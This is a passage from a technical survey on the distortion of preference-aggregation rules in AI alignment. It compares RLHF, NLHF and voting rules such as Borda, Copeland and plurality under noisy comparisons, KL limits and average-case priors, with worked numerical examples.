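The argument is weaker if labellers answer two or more questions each, because a sufficiently elaborate rule might identify the alternative a from patterns within one person's answers. The bound still holds for every rule that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, as Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries do. If the majority's utilities are raised very slightly above ε, a loses every majority comparison and becomes a Condorcet loser, so these rules choose it with probability at most 1/m.

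Social choice theorists usually regard electing a Condorcet loser as a serious defect. But in this population the Condorcet loser is better than every other response by a factor of more than two, and a rule that obeys the axiom against electing Condorcet losers cannot choose it. Anyone who rejects the axiom for this reason needs a rule that distinguishes the cases where a Condorcet loser is worth choosing, and win rates alone don't identify them.

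### Borda and Copeland

The lemma also gives a finite bound for Borda, but Gölz and colleagues have to use it twice. Let w be the Borda winner, and let M be the average utility of the responses it meets in comparisons. The winner's Borda score is at least one half, so the lemma gives M ≤ F · W(w). Its score is also at least as high as that of x*, so

(β/4) · W(w) − s · M ≥ s · W(x*) − (β/4) · M.

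Substituting the limit on M leaves W(x*) ≤ F² · W(w). At β = 4.6 this allows a ratio of 5.5.

They also show that Borda really is worse than maximal lotteries for every β, and that its distortion is at least (1 − o(1))β, which for large β is about twice F. The population behind this result has three responses and three groups. With β = 4.6, one version of it looks like this:

| Share of population | a | b | c |
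|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.9% | 0 | 0 | just over 0.01 |
| **Average utility** | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

Here a and b tie, and c narrowly beats b. If nearly all comparisons include b, each response's Borda score is close to its win rate against b, so c ranks first. Yet a is worth about 3.1 times as much as c and beats it in 50.7% of their direct comparisons, which are too rare to change the ranking. This can also happen when all pairs are compared equally often, if the responses include hundreds of near-identical wordings of b.

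Gölz and colleagues point out that this applies to leaderboards as well as to training. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models, ranks the models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes. Its top model is therefore the Borda winner, and another model could be about β times as useful on average. They are particularly concerned because a model's Borda score depends on which models it is compared with, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

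Alipour and Goyal have since proved that both Borda and Copeland have a distortion of at most 2F, which is 4.7 at β = 4.6. For Borda, this improves on the older bound of F² only when F is above 2, which means β above about 3.8. At β = 2, F² is 1.7 and 2F is 2.6. At β = 4.6, Gölz and colleagues' formula for Borda's lower bound gives 3.15, so Borda's worst-case distortion there is between 3.15 and 4.7, compared with 2.35 for maximal lotteries.

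Their argument is easiest to follow for Copeland. If the Copeland winner w beats x* directly, the lemma limits the ratio to F. If it doesn't, there must be a third response y that beats x* and loses to w, or ties, since x* would otherwise have won more contests than w. Two applications of the lemma, from x* to y and from y to w, would give F² again. Alipour and Goyal instead use y as a yardstick for both. They ask by how much each response's win rate against y exceeds that of a response worth 0 to everyone. For w the excess is at most (β/4) · W(w), and for x* it is at least s · (W(x*) − W(y)). Since w does at least as well against y as x* does,

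W(w) ≥ (W(x*) − W(y)) / F.

If y is worth less than half as much as x*, this makes w worth at least W(x*)/(2F). If y is worth at least half as much as x*, w is worth at least W(y)/F because it beats y, and W(y)/F is at least W(x*)/(2F). For Borda, the average of the other responses replaces y.

They also show that Copeland's distortion approaches or exceeds β as β grows, so neither rule can match maximal lotteries. Randomisation explains part of the gap. Suppose three responses form a cycle, with each beating the next by almost the same small margin. A deterministic rule that uses only who beats whom, or margins rounded to a fixed precision, must pick one response, which may be the worst. Alipour and Goyal construct a cycle in which the best response is worth about (5/8)β times as much as the worst. Every deterministic rule of this kind therefore has a distortion of at least about (5/8)β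 when β is large, while maximal lotteries have about β/2. In the same population, picking one of the three at random would secure more than half of the achievable utility. No one has yet found the best possible bound for deterministic rules in general.

### Rules that need first and last places

Plurality and related voting rules use information that pairwise comparisons don't contain, so Alipour and Goyal assume that every labeller submits a full ranking of all m responses. They generate the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, in which a labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to e^(βu), then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. For any two responses, the probability that one ranks above the other equals the Bradley-Terry probability. The bounds for Borda and Copeland therefore apply to pairwise data too, and the Borda bound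 holds regardless of how often each pair is compared.

The table gives their results alongside the classical bounds and those of Gölz and colleagues. Random dictator picks a labeller at random and outputs that labeller's first choice.

| Rule | Noisy answers: distortion at least | Noisy answers: distortion at most | Error-free answers, unit-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | F (for large m) | F | unbounded |
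| Borda | about β for large β | 2F, or F² if smaller | unbounded |
| Copeland | about β for large β | 2F | unbounded |
| Plurality | about half of e^β or of m, whichever is smaller | e^(2β)/β or m·e^β/(ln(m − 1) + 2) + 1, whichever is smaller | order m² |
| Plurality veto | (β · ln m)/6, for a range of β | no bound known | at least order n/m |
| Random dictator | about m for large β | m·e^β | order m^1.5 |

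With noisy answers, plurality falls far behind two rules that had no guarantee in the classical setting, where plurality was as good as any deterministic rule up to a constant factor. It falls behind because similar responses split the vote. Suppose that 98% of people value 99 wordings of the same good answer at 1 and a bad answer at 0, while the other 2% have the opposite tastes. At β = 4.6, the bad answer gets 1.01% of first places, since its supporters rank it first only half the time. Each good wording gets just under 1.00%, so the bad answer wins, although the average utility of each good wording is 49 times as high. The known upper bound on this ratio for a hundred responses is about 1,500, so plurality's true worst case may be much higher than 49.

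But the two halves of this reversal have different causes. Borda and Copeland improve because of noise. Their bounds hold for all utilities between 0 and 1, which covers every population that unit-sum allows. Plurality's bad result depends on dropping unit-sum. If the utilities of each person in the 98% had to add up to 1, each good wording would be worth only about 0.01 to them, and the bad answer, with an average utility of 0.02, would be the best available. The classical analysis excludes the population that produces plurality's bad result. Without noise and without unit-sum, plurality's distortion is unbounded, so the table does not show that noise harms plurality.

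Plurality veto has the best possible distortion for a deterministic rule under metric costs, but here its distortion grows with m because last places count heavily against a response. In the population Alipour and Goyal construct, half of the labellers value the best response at 0 and most or all of the others only slightly more. They rank it last often enough for their vetoes to eliminate it, although the other half value it at 0.5. The pruned version by Gkatzelis and colleagues has the same lower bound. That bound, (β · ln m)/6, exceeds Borda's guarantee of roughly β only when there are more than about 400 responses, so it doesn't show that plurality veto is the worse rule for a shortlist of ten. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) warns more generally that the constants hidden in asymptotic bounds can make a large difference even when they are small.

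Random dictator can fail even when everyone agrees. Suppose one response out of a thousand is worth 1 to everybody and the rest are worth nothing. At β = 4.6, a labeller ranks the good response first only 9% of the time, because 999 bad ones compete with it, so the rule achieves only 9% of the possible utility. Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries would all choose the good response, because it wins 99% of its pairwise comparisons.

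### What the noise has to be like

These guarantees get worse as labellers get more reliable. F rises with β without limit, because more reliable answers reveal less about how much people care. Alipour and Goyal compare the set-up to smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses the worst input and random noise then perturbs it.

Very noisy labellers have a drawback too. The bounds assume unlimited data, and noisier answers require more comparisons to show which option people value more. Suppose everyone values x at 0.6 and y at 0.5. At β = 4.6, x wins 61% of comparisons, and fewer than 80 comparisons are enough to put the win rate two standard errors above one half. At β = 0.1, F is almost exactly 1, but x wins only 50.25% of comparisons, and reaching the same confidence takes about 160,000 comparisons. For this reason, the finite-sample bounds of Gölz and colleagues contain an error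 term proportional to 1/β.

β also depends on where the utility scale begins and ends. The figure of 4.6 assumes a 1% chance that a labeller prefers the worst response to the best. If the set of responses includes gibberish that labellers would prefer to an excellent answer only once in a million comparisons, β is 13.8 and F is 6.9. The guarantee is then much weaker, even though the same labellers answer in the same way.

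These bounds depend most on the assumption that everyone has the same β, which makes consistency a measure of how much a person cares. A labeller who hardly minds which response wins, but studies both and always picks the marginally better one, looks exactly like someone with strong feelings. If all the labellers in the a, b, c, d profile worked like this, they would always choose c over the responses they like slightly less. Then c would again win two thirds of its comparisons, and Borda would again choose it. Developers who train labellers to follow detailed guidelines consistently may be removing the mistakes that the bounds depend on.

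### Ratios and absolute losses

In the population that proves the lower bound, a rule that fails to choose response a has a small absolute loss of 0.0229 − 0.0098, or about 0.013, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a population where the best response averages 0.9 and the rule's choice averages 0.6, the ratio is only 1.5, but the loss is 0.3, about 23 times as large.

The ratio is high in the first population because nearly everyone gets almost nothing from any response. Suppose we add 0.5 to all of the majority's utilities, so that its members value a at 0.5 and the other responses at 0.51. Nobody's answers change, and the loss is still 0.013. But the averages are now 0.511 and 0.498, so the ratio falls from 2.35 to 1.03.

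Alipour and Goyal acknowledge that the criterion is unstable because labellers in their model compare responses by the difference in utility, while distortion measures the outcome by a ratio. If everyone values x at 0.02 and y at 0.001, x is twenty times as good by the ratio, but y still wins 48% of comparisons at β = 4.6.

A different population matters more to a developer who cares about absolute losses. All the win rates are still one half and β is still 4.6, but 41% of people value a at 1 and the other responses at 0, while 59% value a at 0 and the other responses at 0.36. The average value is 0.41 for a and 0.21 for the others. The ratio, 1.9, is lower than before, but the loss is 0.20, fifteen times as large. This is about the largest average loss possible at this β when answers are evenly split. It is also the largest loss that maximal lotteries can have on any population, because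 they win at least half their comparisons with the best response.

Judging rules by absolute loss instead of a ratio changes the verdict even when answers contain no errors. If c is the Condorcet winner, at least half of the labellers like it no less than the best response, and the others lose at most 1 each by getting c instead. The average loss is therefore never more than 0.5, although the ratio has no limit. Plurality's average loss can be close to 1. In the earlier example with 99 good wordings, the bad answer wins with 2% of first places and the loss is 0.96. The classical result that plurality beats every Condorcet rule therefore depends on the unit-sum assumption and the use of a ratio, as well as on error-free answers.

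The ratio does have one practical advantage. If a rule achieves at least 1/F of the best average utility on every prompt, it also achieves at least 1/F of the best total across prompts. The total may be much closer to the optimum than this bound guarantees, because the prompts with the worst ratios can have very little utility at stake. For example, if a rule faces the minority population on one prompt in ten and picks the best response, worth 0.8 on average, on the other nine, its overall ratio is 1.002.

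## Does RLHF fail the worst-case test when the model must stay near its starting point?

RLHF can fail badly, but only if the labellers compare responses that the model almost never writes. Gölz and colleagues prove that under a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β, while NLHF keeps the bound F that maximal lotteries have without a limit (2.35 at β = 4.6). Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. Without the mismatch, they find a version of RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible rule.

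### Distortion with a KL limit

The KL divergence of a policy π from the reference policy is the sum over responses of π(y) · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Moving all the probability to a response that the reference policy produces half the time gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the reference policy produces the response once in a million times, the divergence is about 13.8. If the limit is below that, no training method can move all the probability to the second response, however good that response is.

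It would be unfair to blame the method for that, so Gölz and colleagues compare it with the best policy that obeys the same limit τ:

distortion(f) = max over D, π_ref and τ of [ max over π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ of W_D(π) / W_D(π_f) ].

A distortion of 1 now means only that the method did as well as any policy within the allowed distance of the reference policy. That distance has to be fixed in advance. If the benchmark depended on how far the trained policy had moved, a method that returned the reference policy unchanged would have a distortion of 1.

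Developers usually penalise distance from the reference policy instead of limiting it, but the two are equivalent in this setting. The best policy under a penalty is also the best policy under a limit equal to its own distance from the reference, so upper bounds on distortion under a limit also hold under a penalty.

### Why the size of the scores matters

If the model can move any distance from its starting point, RLHF puts all the probability on the response with the highest score, so the result depends only on which response that is. But when the model must stay close, it can change only a limited amount, and the gaps between scores determine how it divides that change between several improvements.

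Suppose responses A, B and C have average utilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy writes them 2%, 49% and 49% of the time. Under a KL limit of 0.5, the best policy mostly replaces C with B, which adds relatively little divergence because B is already common, and reaches an average utility of 0.48. Now suppose the fitted scores are 5, 0.1 and 0, which rank the responses correctly but greatly exaggerate A's lead. RLHF then uses the allowed divergence to raise A from 2% to 27%, still writes C 35% of the time, and reaches an average utility of only 0.35.

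*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) distinguishes two measures of regret. The first falls to zero once the fitted reward identifies the best response to each prompt. The second, which includes the KL penalty, falls to zero only when the trained policy assigns the right probability to every response.

When people disagree, fitted scores often get the gaps in average utility between responses wrong. In the earlier example, the gap between P and Q is about a third of the gap between Q and R, but nearly half in the fitted scores. When the model must stay near its starting point, the order of the responses below the top one also matters, since the model may be unable to reach the top response. The example that Gölz and colleagues use against RLHF depends on such an error.

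### A population that misleads RLHF

Suppose there are three responses, x, y and z. 95% of people love z, mildly like x, and get nothing from y. The other 5% want only y. The majority's utility for x is 1/β, which is about 0.22 when β = 4.6.

| Share of population | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average utility** | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The best response is z, and x is about four times as good as y. If labellers compare x and y directly, x wins 70% of the time.

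Now suppose that z makes up 98% of the responses in the comparison data, and x and y make up 1% each. Nearly all the evidence about x and y then comes from comparisons with z, which both usually lose. Members of the majority pick x over z 2.7% of the time and y over z 1.0% of the time, so their preference for x over y produces a difference of less than two percentage points. Members of the minority pick y over z 99% of the time and, being indifferent between x and z, pick x over z 50% of the time, a difference of 49 points. Over the whole population, y wins 5.9% of its comparisons with z and x wins 5.0%.

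RLHF therefore gives y a slightly higher score than x. The fitted scores imply that y beats x in 52% of direct comparisons, although it actually wins 30%. No set of scores can match all three win rates, and the fitting procedure gives up accuracy on the pair that hardly ever appears in the data.

This would do no harm if the model could learn to write z, which has by far the highest score. But suppose the reference policy writes x and y about half the time each and almost never writes z. A KL limit of ln 2 lets the model move freely between x and y but not reach z. RLHF then trains the model to write y, which has an average utility of 0.05, even though x has an average utility of 0.21.

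The problem gets worse as labellers become more reliable. The majority's answers when comparing x with z and y with z both approach certainty, and the difference between them shrinks in proportion to e^(−β), so an ever smaller minority can outweigh it. The table shows the smallest minority that puts y level with x when almost all comparisons involve z, and how much better x is in that case.

| β | Minority share | Average utility of x divided by that of y | F, the bound for NLHF |
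|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 3.3% | 6.4 | 2.35 |
| 7 | 0.31% | 46 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.016% | 640 | 5.0 |

The ratio is close to e^β/(3.4β). Without a KL limit, by contrast, RLHF's distortion is at most 2F, or roughly β.

The developer need not have favoured z deliberately when choosing pairs. In the full proof, every response is equally likely to appear in a comparison, but at least 4e^β responses (about 400 at β = 4.6) are copies of z.

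### How rare z has to be

RLHF does this badly only if the reference policy produces z extremely rarely. In the population with the 5% minority, the fitted score of z is about 2.8 above the other two, while y is only 0.08 above x. Unless z is that rare, RLHF can improve its objective far more by making z more likely than by choosing between x and y.

Suppose the reference policy writes z once in a million responses. Under the same limit of ln 2, RLHF raises z to about 7% of responses and splits the rest roughly 58 to 42 between y and x. Its average utility is 0.17, and the best policy within the limit achieves 0.22, so the ratio is only 1.27. The ratio reaches 3.3 if the reference policy writes z about once in 10^43 responses, and approaches 4.1 as the probability of z goes to zero.

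The mistake about x and y also disappears if labellers compare responses drawn from the reference policy. Almost every comparison between two different responses is then between x and y. Since x wins 70% of these, RLHF gives x the higher score and chooses it.

### Pairs that are not drawn independently

The results so far apply when the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. Many developers choose pairs differently, such as by matching responses of similar quality. Gölz and colleagues prove that when the draws are not independent, RLHF's distortion has no bound in terms of β, even without a KL limit.

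Their proof uses a chain of responses and three equally large groups. Everybody values the first response at one third. To make the next response, take the group that likes the current one most and reduce its utility to zero, then raise the utility of each of the other two groups by slightly less than half that amount. Average utility falls at every step, yet each response beats the one before it, because two groups prefer it and the logistic curve discounts the larger loss of the third. At β = 4.6 the chain starts like this:

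| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.326 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.308 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.270 | 54.3% |

If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours, the fitted scores rise along the chain and RLHF chooses the last response. By the tenth response, average utility has fallen to 0.18. The first response would beat the tenth in 66% of direct comparisons, but labellers rarely see that pair.

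The earlier bounds for the Borda rule don't apply here, because RLHF no longer follows that rule when the pairs are correlated. The fitting procedure weights each comparison by how often it occurs, so a response can get a high score by narrowly beating one weak neighbour. If a developer computed each pair's win rate separately and then took a plain average for each response, the method would be the Borda rule again, with its bound of 2F.

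The ratio between the first and last responses grows without bound, but slowly, roughly with the square root of the length of the chain. At β = 4.6, it is about 6 after a hundred responses and takes about 260 responses to reach 10.

Gölz and colleagues think this result adds to the concern about Chatbot Arena's uneven sampling of models. If the site matched each model mainly with its neighbours in the ranking, the comparisons would resemble the chain, and the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than one far below it. This is possible in theory, but they offer no evidence that any actual leaderboard contains such a chain. They leave open whether adaptive sampling biases the rankings in practice, and whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would be more robust.

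### Why NLHF keeps its bound

The proof for maximal lotteries needs only one change to cover a KL limit. In NLHF with a limit, both players in the game must choose policies that obey it. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every policy within the limit, including π*, the one with the highest average utility. The linearisation lemma then gives the same bound as before, W(π*)/W(π_NLHF) ≤ F.

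This argument doesn't depend on the reference policy, the size of the limit or how often labellers see each pair. In the population with x, y and z, NLHF uses the direct win rate between x and y, so it chooses x when it can't choose z. The argument doesn't require the KL divergence either, only that the set of permitted policies be closed and convex. The bound therefore also holds for a limit on the χ² divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses that divergence to counter overoptimisation, the decline in a model's quality as training pushes it towards high scores from a fixed reward model.

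NLHF with a penalty guarantees that the trained policy achieves at least 1/F of the average utility of any policy no further from the reference.

The guarantee assumes that the developer knows every win rate, but estimating the win rate of a rare pair takes many comparisons. If 1% of responses are x and 1% are y, only one comparison in 5,000 is between the two. A win rate of 70% is two standard errors above one half after about 22 comparisons of that pair, and collecting those takes more than 100,000 comparisons in total. Accordingly, the error term in the finite-sample bound of Gölz and colleagues grows as the rarest response becomes rarer.

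A real language model has too many possible responses for labellers to compare every pair, so a developer who uses NLHF must predict most win rates from similar comparisons. The theory doesn't cover errors in those predictions. Gölz and colleagues treat each prompt separately and set aside generalisation from one to another. In practice, NLHF might therefore also misjudge x and y if the predictions came mostly from comparisons with z.

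### The reply from Oko and colleagues

Gölz and colleagues note that their exponential result relies on a difference between μ, the distribution that supplies responses for comparison, and the reference policy. They left open the case where the two are the same. For that case, they knew only the lower bound of about β that RLHF already has without a KL limit.

Oko and colleagues, including Nika Haghtalab, who co-wrote the first paper, fill this gap for RLHF with clipped rewards. They measure the mismatch between μ and the reference policy by B, an upper bound on the log of the ratio of the probabilities the two give to a response. For several ranges of the KL penalty's strength, they prove upper and lower bounds on distortion that match up to constants and logarithmic factors. In a range they call representative, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. When μ equals the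 reference policy, the distortion is of order β. RLHF is then optimal up to a constant, because no rule can have distortion below F, which is about β/2 for large β.

The lower bound means that some populations make clipped RLHF's distortion about as large as βB, so mismatch still increases distortion, though no longer exponentially.

Clipping, which keeps the scores within a fixed range, helps in the population with x, y and z, where x and y both score about 2.8 below z. Suppose the developer raises every score that is more than 2 below the top to exactly 2 below. Then x and y are tied, and if z is out of reach, RLHF gives each a probability of one half, as in the reference policy. This raises the average utility from 0.05 to 0.13, and the ratio of the best policy's average utility to RLHF's falls from 4.1 to 1.6. But clipping would also discard the difference between x and y if the scores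 had put them in the right order.

The distortion of plain RLHF is not of order βB at every penalty strength. Suppose we have the same three responses and a minority of about 10 · e^(−β). For large β, y scores about 0.35 above x, and both score roughly β below z. If the penalty strength is 1/(3β), RLHF makes y more than e^β times as likely as x. z remains unlikely if the reference policy gives it a probability of e^(−4β²). B is then of order β², so βB is of order β³, but the distortion is about e^β/(10β), which is far larger when β is large. Clipping, the restriction to certain penalty strengths, or both must therefore account for part of the improvement.

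The practical difference between the two results is also smaller than "exponential" and "linear" suggest. At β = 4.6, x is at most about 11 times as good as y in the three-response population, however much the majority likes x. If the reference policy gives a common response a probability of one in a million, B is about 14 and βB is about 63. The unknown constants make these figures hard to compare, but at this β a bound of order βB does not rule out a loss as bad as the example's. The bounds differ clearly only when labellers are more reliable.

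The theorem in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* is weaker than the paper's conference summary, which describes RLHF without a mismatch as nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. Even under the optimal bound, people could get only 43% of the achievable utility at β = 4.6, and a bound that is optimal up to a constant may allow less.

### What the worst case ranges over

Both papers judge RLHF by its result on the least favourable population. Their conclusions differ mainly because they take the worst case over different combinations of reference policy and sampling scheme.

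| Setting | RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit, pair members drawn independently | about β for large β | F |
| Any KL limit, reference policy and μ | at least exponential in β | F |
| Correlated pairs | unbounded | F |
| KL penalty, mismatch of at most B, clipped rewards | order βB in a representative range, up to logarithmic factors | F |
| KL penalty, μ equal to the reference policy, clipped rewards | order β | F |

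The case for a worst-case criterion is that the developer doesn't know people's utilities. That reason doesn't extend to the reference policy, which the developer has access to, or to the sampling scheme, which the developer often chooses. A guarantee that depends on B is more useful here than one that covers every possible mismatch, because the developer can estimate and influence B.

The wider worst case is still useful to someone who has to choose a method before knowing where the data will come from, because it shows that NLHF's guarantee, unlike RLHF's, holds even when the data is sampled carelessly. This robustness counts in NLHF's favour, but it doesn't show that RLHF gives poor results on the data developers usually have.

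### How large the mismatch is in practice

Some mismatch is normal. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov) analyses offline methods, which use a fixed set of sampled responses and people's preferences between them. If a developer collects comparisons from one model and uses them to train a newer one, μ reflects the responses the old model tended to produce. The new reference policy may rarely produce the answers that labellers saw and often produce answers unlike any of them.

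No one seems to have published a measurement of B for a real preference dataset, but arithmetic suggests that it could be large. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an older model gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability 10% higher than the new one does, the whole answer is 2.6 trillion times as likely under the older model. The log ratio is 28.6, even though the two models differ only slightly on each token. B must be at least as large as the log ratio of the most extreme response.

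This probably overstates the problem. Wordings that everybody values equally can count as a single response, and the combined probability of thousands of them may be close under both models even if their individual probabilities are not. The problem remains if labellers mostly saw kinds of answers that the new model doesn't write. For instance, the older model may have written long answers and the new one short answers, so the data contain little evidence about which short answers people prefer.

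A developer can check for this by estimating how often each kind of answer appears in the comparison data and in fresh samples from the reference policy. If the two differ a lot, the direct remedy is to collect new comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. Training then changes the model's distribution of responses, so a developer who trains in several rounds, each starting from the latest model, would need new comparisons each round to keep μ equal to the reference policy.

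## How is an average-case guarantee defined, and which rules does it favour?

An average-case guarantee starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the utilities that labellers might have, and ranks rules by the average utility people can expect. If labellers are independent and the prior is the same for every response, the best rule is a scoring rule, which gives points for each position in a ranking. The best number of points for each position depends on the prior. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best rule is Borda, which has no finite guarantee in the classical worst case.

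Like the classical worst-case theory, this work mostly assumes that labellers submit complete rankings without error.

### The best rule for a known prior

Suppose there are n labellers, and each of their utilities for the m responses is an independent draw from the same distribution. We see only the rankings σ. The expected average utility of a response x is then

E[W(x) | σ] = (1/n) · Σ E[u_i(x) | σ], summed over labellers i.

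Since labellers are independent, other people's rankings contain no information about u_i(x). Labeller i's own ranking shows only that x is, say, the kth largest of m draws. Let s_k be the expected value of the kth largest draw. It is the same for every labeller and every response, so

E[W(x) | σ] = Σ (share of labellers who rank x in position k) · s_k, summed over positions k.

This is x's average score under the rule that gives s_k points for position k. On every profile, that rule therefore picks the response with the highest expected average utility, so no other rule can do better.

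For the uniform distribution from 0 to 1, we can find s_k by placing m + 1 random points on a circle of circumference 1 and cutting the circle at one of them. The other m points are then independent uniform draws on a line from 0 to 1, and they divide it into m + 1 gaps. By symmetry, each gap has an expected length of 1/(m + 1). The kth largest draw has m + 1 − k gaps below it, so

s_k = (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1).

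These points are evenly spaced, which makes the rule equivalent to Borda.

Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) give the direct proof in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*. Boutilier and colleagues reached the result independently, by showing that the best rule satisfies a set of axioms that only scoring rules satisfy. Their assumption is weaker, because it allows one labeller's utilities to depend on each other as long as the prior is neutral, meaning that swapping the names of the responses leaves it unchanged. Both groups credit unpublished work from 1978 by Weber, who assumed uniform utilities and found that, as the numbers grow large, Borda is the best among scoring rules and a slight generalisation of them. According to *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026), Pivato later showed that Borda is very likely to pick the response with the highest average utility under a range of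 distributions.

### The same rankings under different priors

In the earlier profile of a, b, c and d, three equal groups each have a different favourite and all rank c second. Borda chooses c, which is a poor choice in the worst case because people may value only their favourites. The table shows the value of c under four priors.

| Prior for each labeller | 1st place | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Expected average for c | For a, b and d |
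|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| Pareto with mean 1.5 | 2.21 | 1.47 | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| One random response worth 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Under the uniform prior, c is clearly best, and under the exponential prior it is narrowly best. The Pareto distribution has a heavier tail, so favourites are sometimes worth far more than anything else, and c falls slightly behind. If only favourites have any value, c is the worst choice.

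In all of these cases, c is best exactly when a second choice is worth more than an average response. This is because the points for the four places add up to four times the prior's mean, everyone ranks c second, and a, b and d share the remaining points equally. For example, if each response is worth 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, c is best when p is above about 23%.

Whether RLHF or NLHF does better can also depend on the prior. In the earlier example, where 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the Borda rule picks B and maximal lotteries pick A. Under a uniform prior, B has an expected average utility of 0.60 and A has 0.55, so Borda picks the better response. Under an exponential prior A and B tie exactly, and under a prior where only favourites matter A is better. In the noisy worst-case setting, by contrast, maximal lotteries have the better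 guarantee at every β.

Apesteguia and colleagues describe in general how the shape of the prior affects the points. If its density rises with utility, people like most responses, so their top choices are worth about the same, the gaps in expected utility widen towards the bottom, and the best rule resembles the veto rule. With four responses and a density of 2u, for example, the expected utilities from first to last place are 0.89, 0.76, 0.61 and 0.41. If the density falls instead, people like few responses, the gaps widen towards the top, and the best rule resembles plurality. A bell-shaped prior makes the gaps largest at both ends. A polarised prior, under which people either love or hate most responses, makes them largest in the middle.

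A developer could use this to choose a rule for a shortlist of candidate answers. The best rule gives heavy weight to last-place rankings when nearly all the answers are good and a few are terrible, and to first-place rankings when nearly all are useless.

### Expected distortion has several definitions

Expected average utility is an absolute measure. Several papers instead average a ratio like the one in worst-case distortion, but they average it in different ways, which can change which rule performs best.

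In the earlier example of ten equally likely populations, rule 2 has a welfare ratio of 1.5 in all ten, while rule 1 has a ratio of 1 in nine and 5 in the tenth. If rule 1's ratio in the tenth were 8 instead, rule 2 would have the lower mean ratio, 1.5 against 1.7, but rule 1 would have the larger mean share of the optimum, 0.91 against 0.67. One bad case can dominate the mean ratio because a ratio can grow without limit, whereas a share can't fall below 0.

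Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023) use the mean share in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*. They point out that the mean ratio can be infinite even under ordinary-looking distributions on the interval from 0 to 1.

Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, divide one expectation by another:

average distortion = E[best achievable utility] / E[utility the rule achieves].

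This gives more weight to populations where the best response is worth more. If the best response is worth 1 in all ten populations, rule 1 has an average distortion of 1.10 and does better than rule 2. If the best response is worth 0.1 in the first nine and 1 in the tenth, rule 1's average distortion rises to 1.85 and rule 2 does better.

The two papers also take the worst case over different things. Gonczarowski and colleagues average over the utilities that could lie behind a given profile, then require the result to be good on every profile. They imagine an official who chooses a rule because it should do well on average. Once the votes are in, a newspaper could report that the winner is probably a poor one given those rankings. A guarantee for every profile rules that out. Caragiannis and Fehrs average over profiles as well as utilities, but take the worst case over a family of priors.

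With two responses, majority rule maximises both expected utility and the expected share of the optimum, whatever distribution the independent utilities come from. With five or more responses, Gonczarowski and colleagues show that the rule with the highest expected utility can have an expected share lower than the best possible by a factor of order m. Their example needs a prior that changes with the number of labellers and responses. If the prior is fixed and there are enough labellers, the rule that maximises expected utility is also nearly optimal for the expected share, because average utilities in a large group are close to their expected values.

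### A prior that defeats every rule

Averaging does not always give better bounds than the worst case. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that every rule has an average distortion of at least order m under some prior. Picking a response at random already guarantees a distortion of at most m.

In the proof, each labeller values each response at 1 with probability 1/(nm), and at 0 otherwise. With 100 responses and 3,000 labellers, that probability is one in 300,000. There is at least a 63% chance that some labeller values some response at 1, so the best response has an expected total utility of at least 0.63. When this happens, there is usually only one such labeller, who values only one response at 1. That labeller ranks it first, but the other 2,999 also rank some response first, breaking their ties at random, and the rankings don't show which labeller has the nonzero value. Any rule therefore achieves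 an expected total utility of at most 0.04, so the ratio between the two is above 15.

This prior is extreme, and the absolute loss is negligible because there is so little utility to lose. At the other extreme, if utilities are uniformly distributed between any two non-negative numbers a and b, ignoring the rankings gives an average distortion of at most 2, because the expected average utility is (a + b)/2 and no response can be worth more than b. An average-case bound therefore depends heavily on which priors it covers.

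Caragiannis and Fehrs also show that learning one utility value from each labeller can keep average distortion to at most 27, for any number of labellers and responses. Their result assumes that utilities are 0 or 1 and that each is 1 with a known probability p. Each labeller reports their utility for the response they rank in position pm (rounded down, and at least first), where m is the number of responses. With ten responses and p = 0.3, this is their third choice. If they value it at 1, they must also value their first and second choices at 1. The method picks the response with the most utilities known to be 1. In the worst case over populations, no deterministic method that learns one such value per labeller can achieve distortion better than order √m.

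### Binomial voting

The best scoring rule depends on the prior, which a developer may not know. Gonczarowski and colleagues look for one rule that works reasonably well under many priors. They first show that no rule does so under every prior. For any share, however small, there are two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 and a profile for which no response achieves that share of the best expected utility under both distributions.

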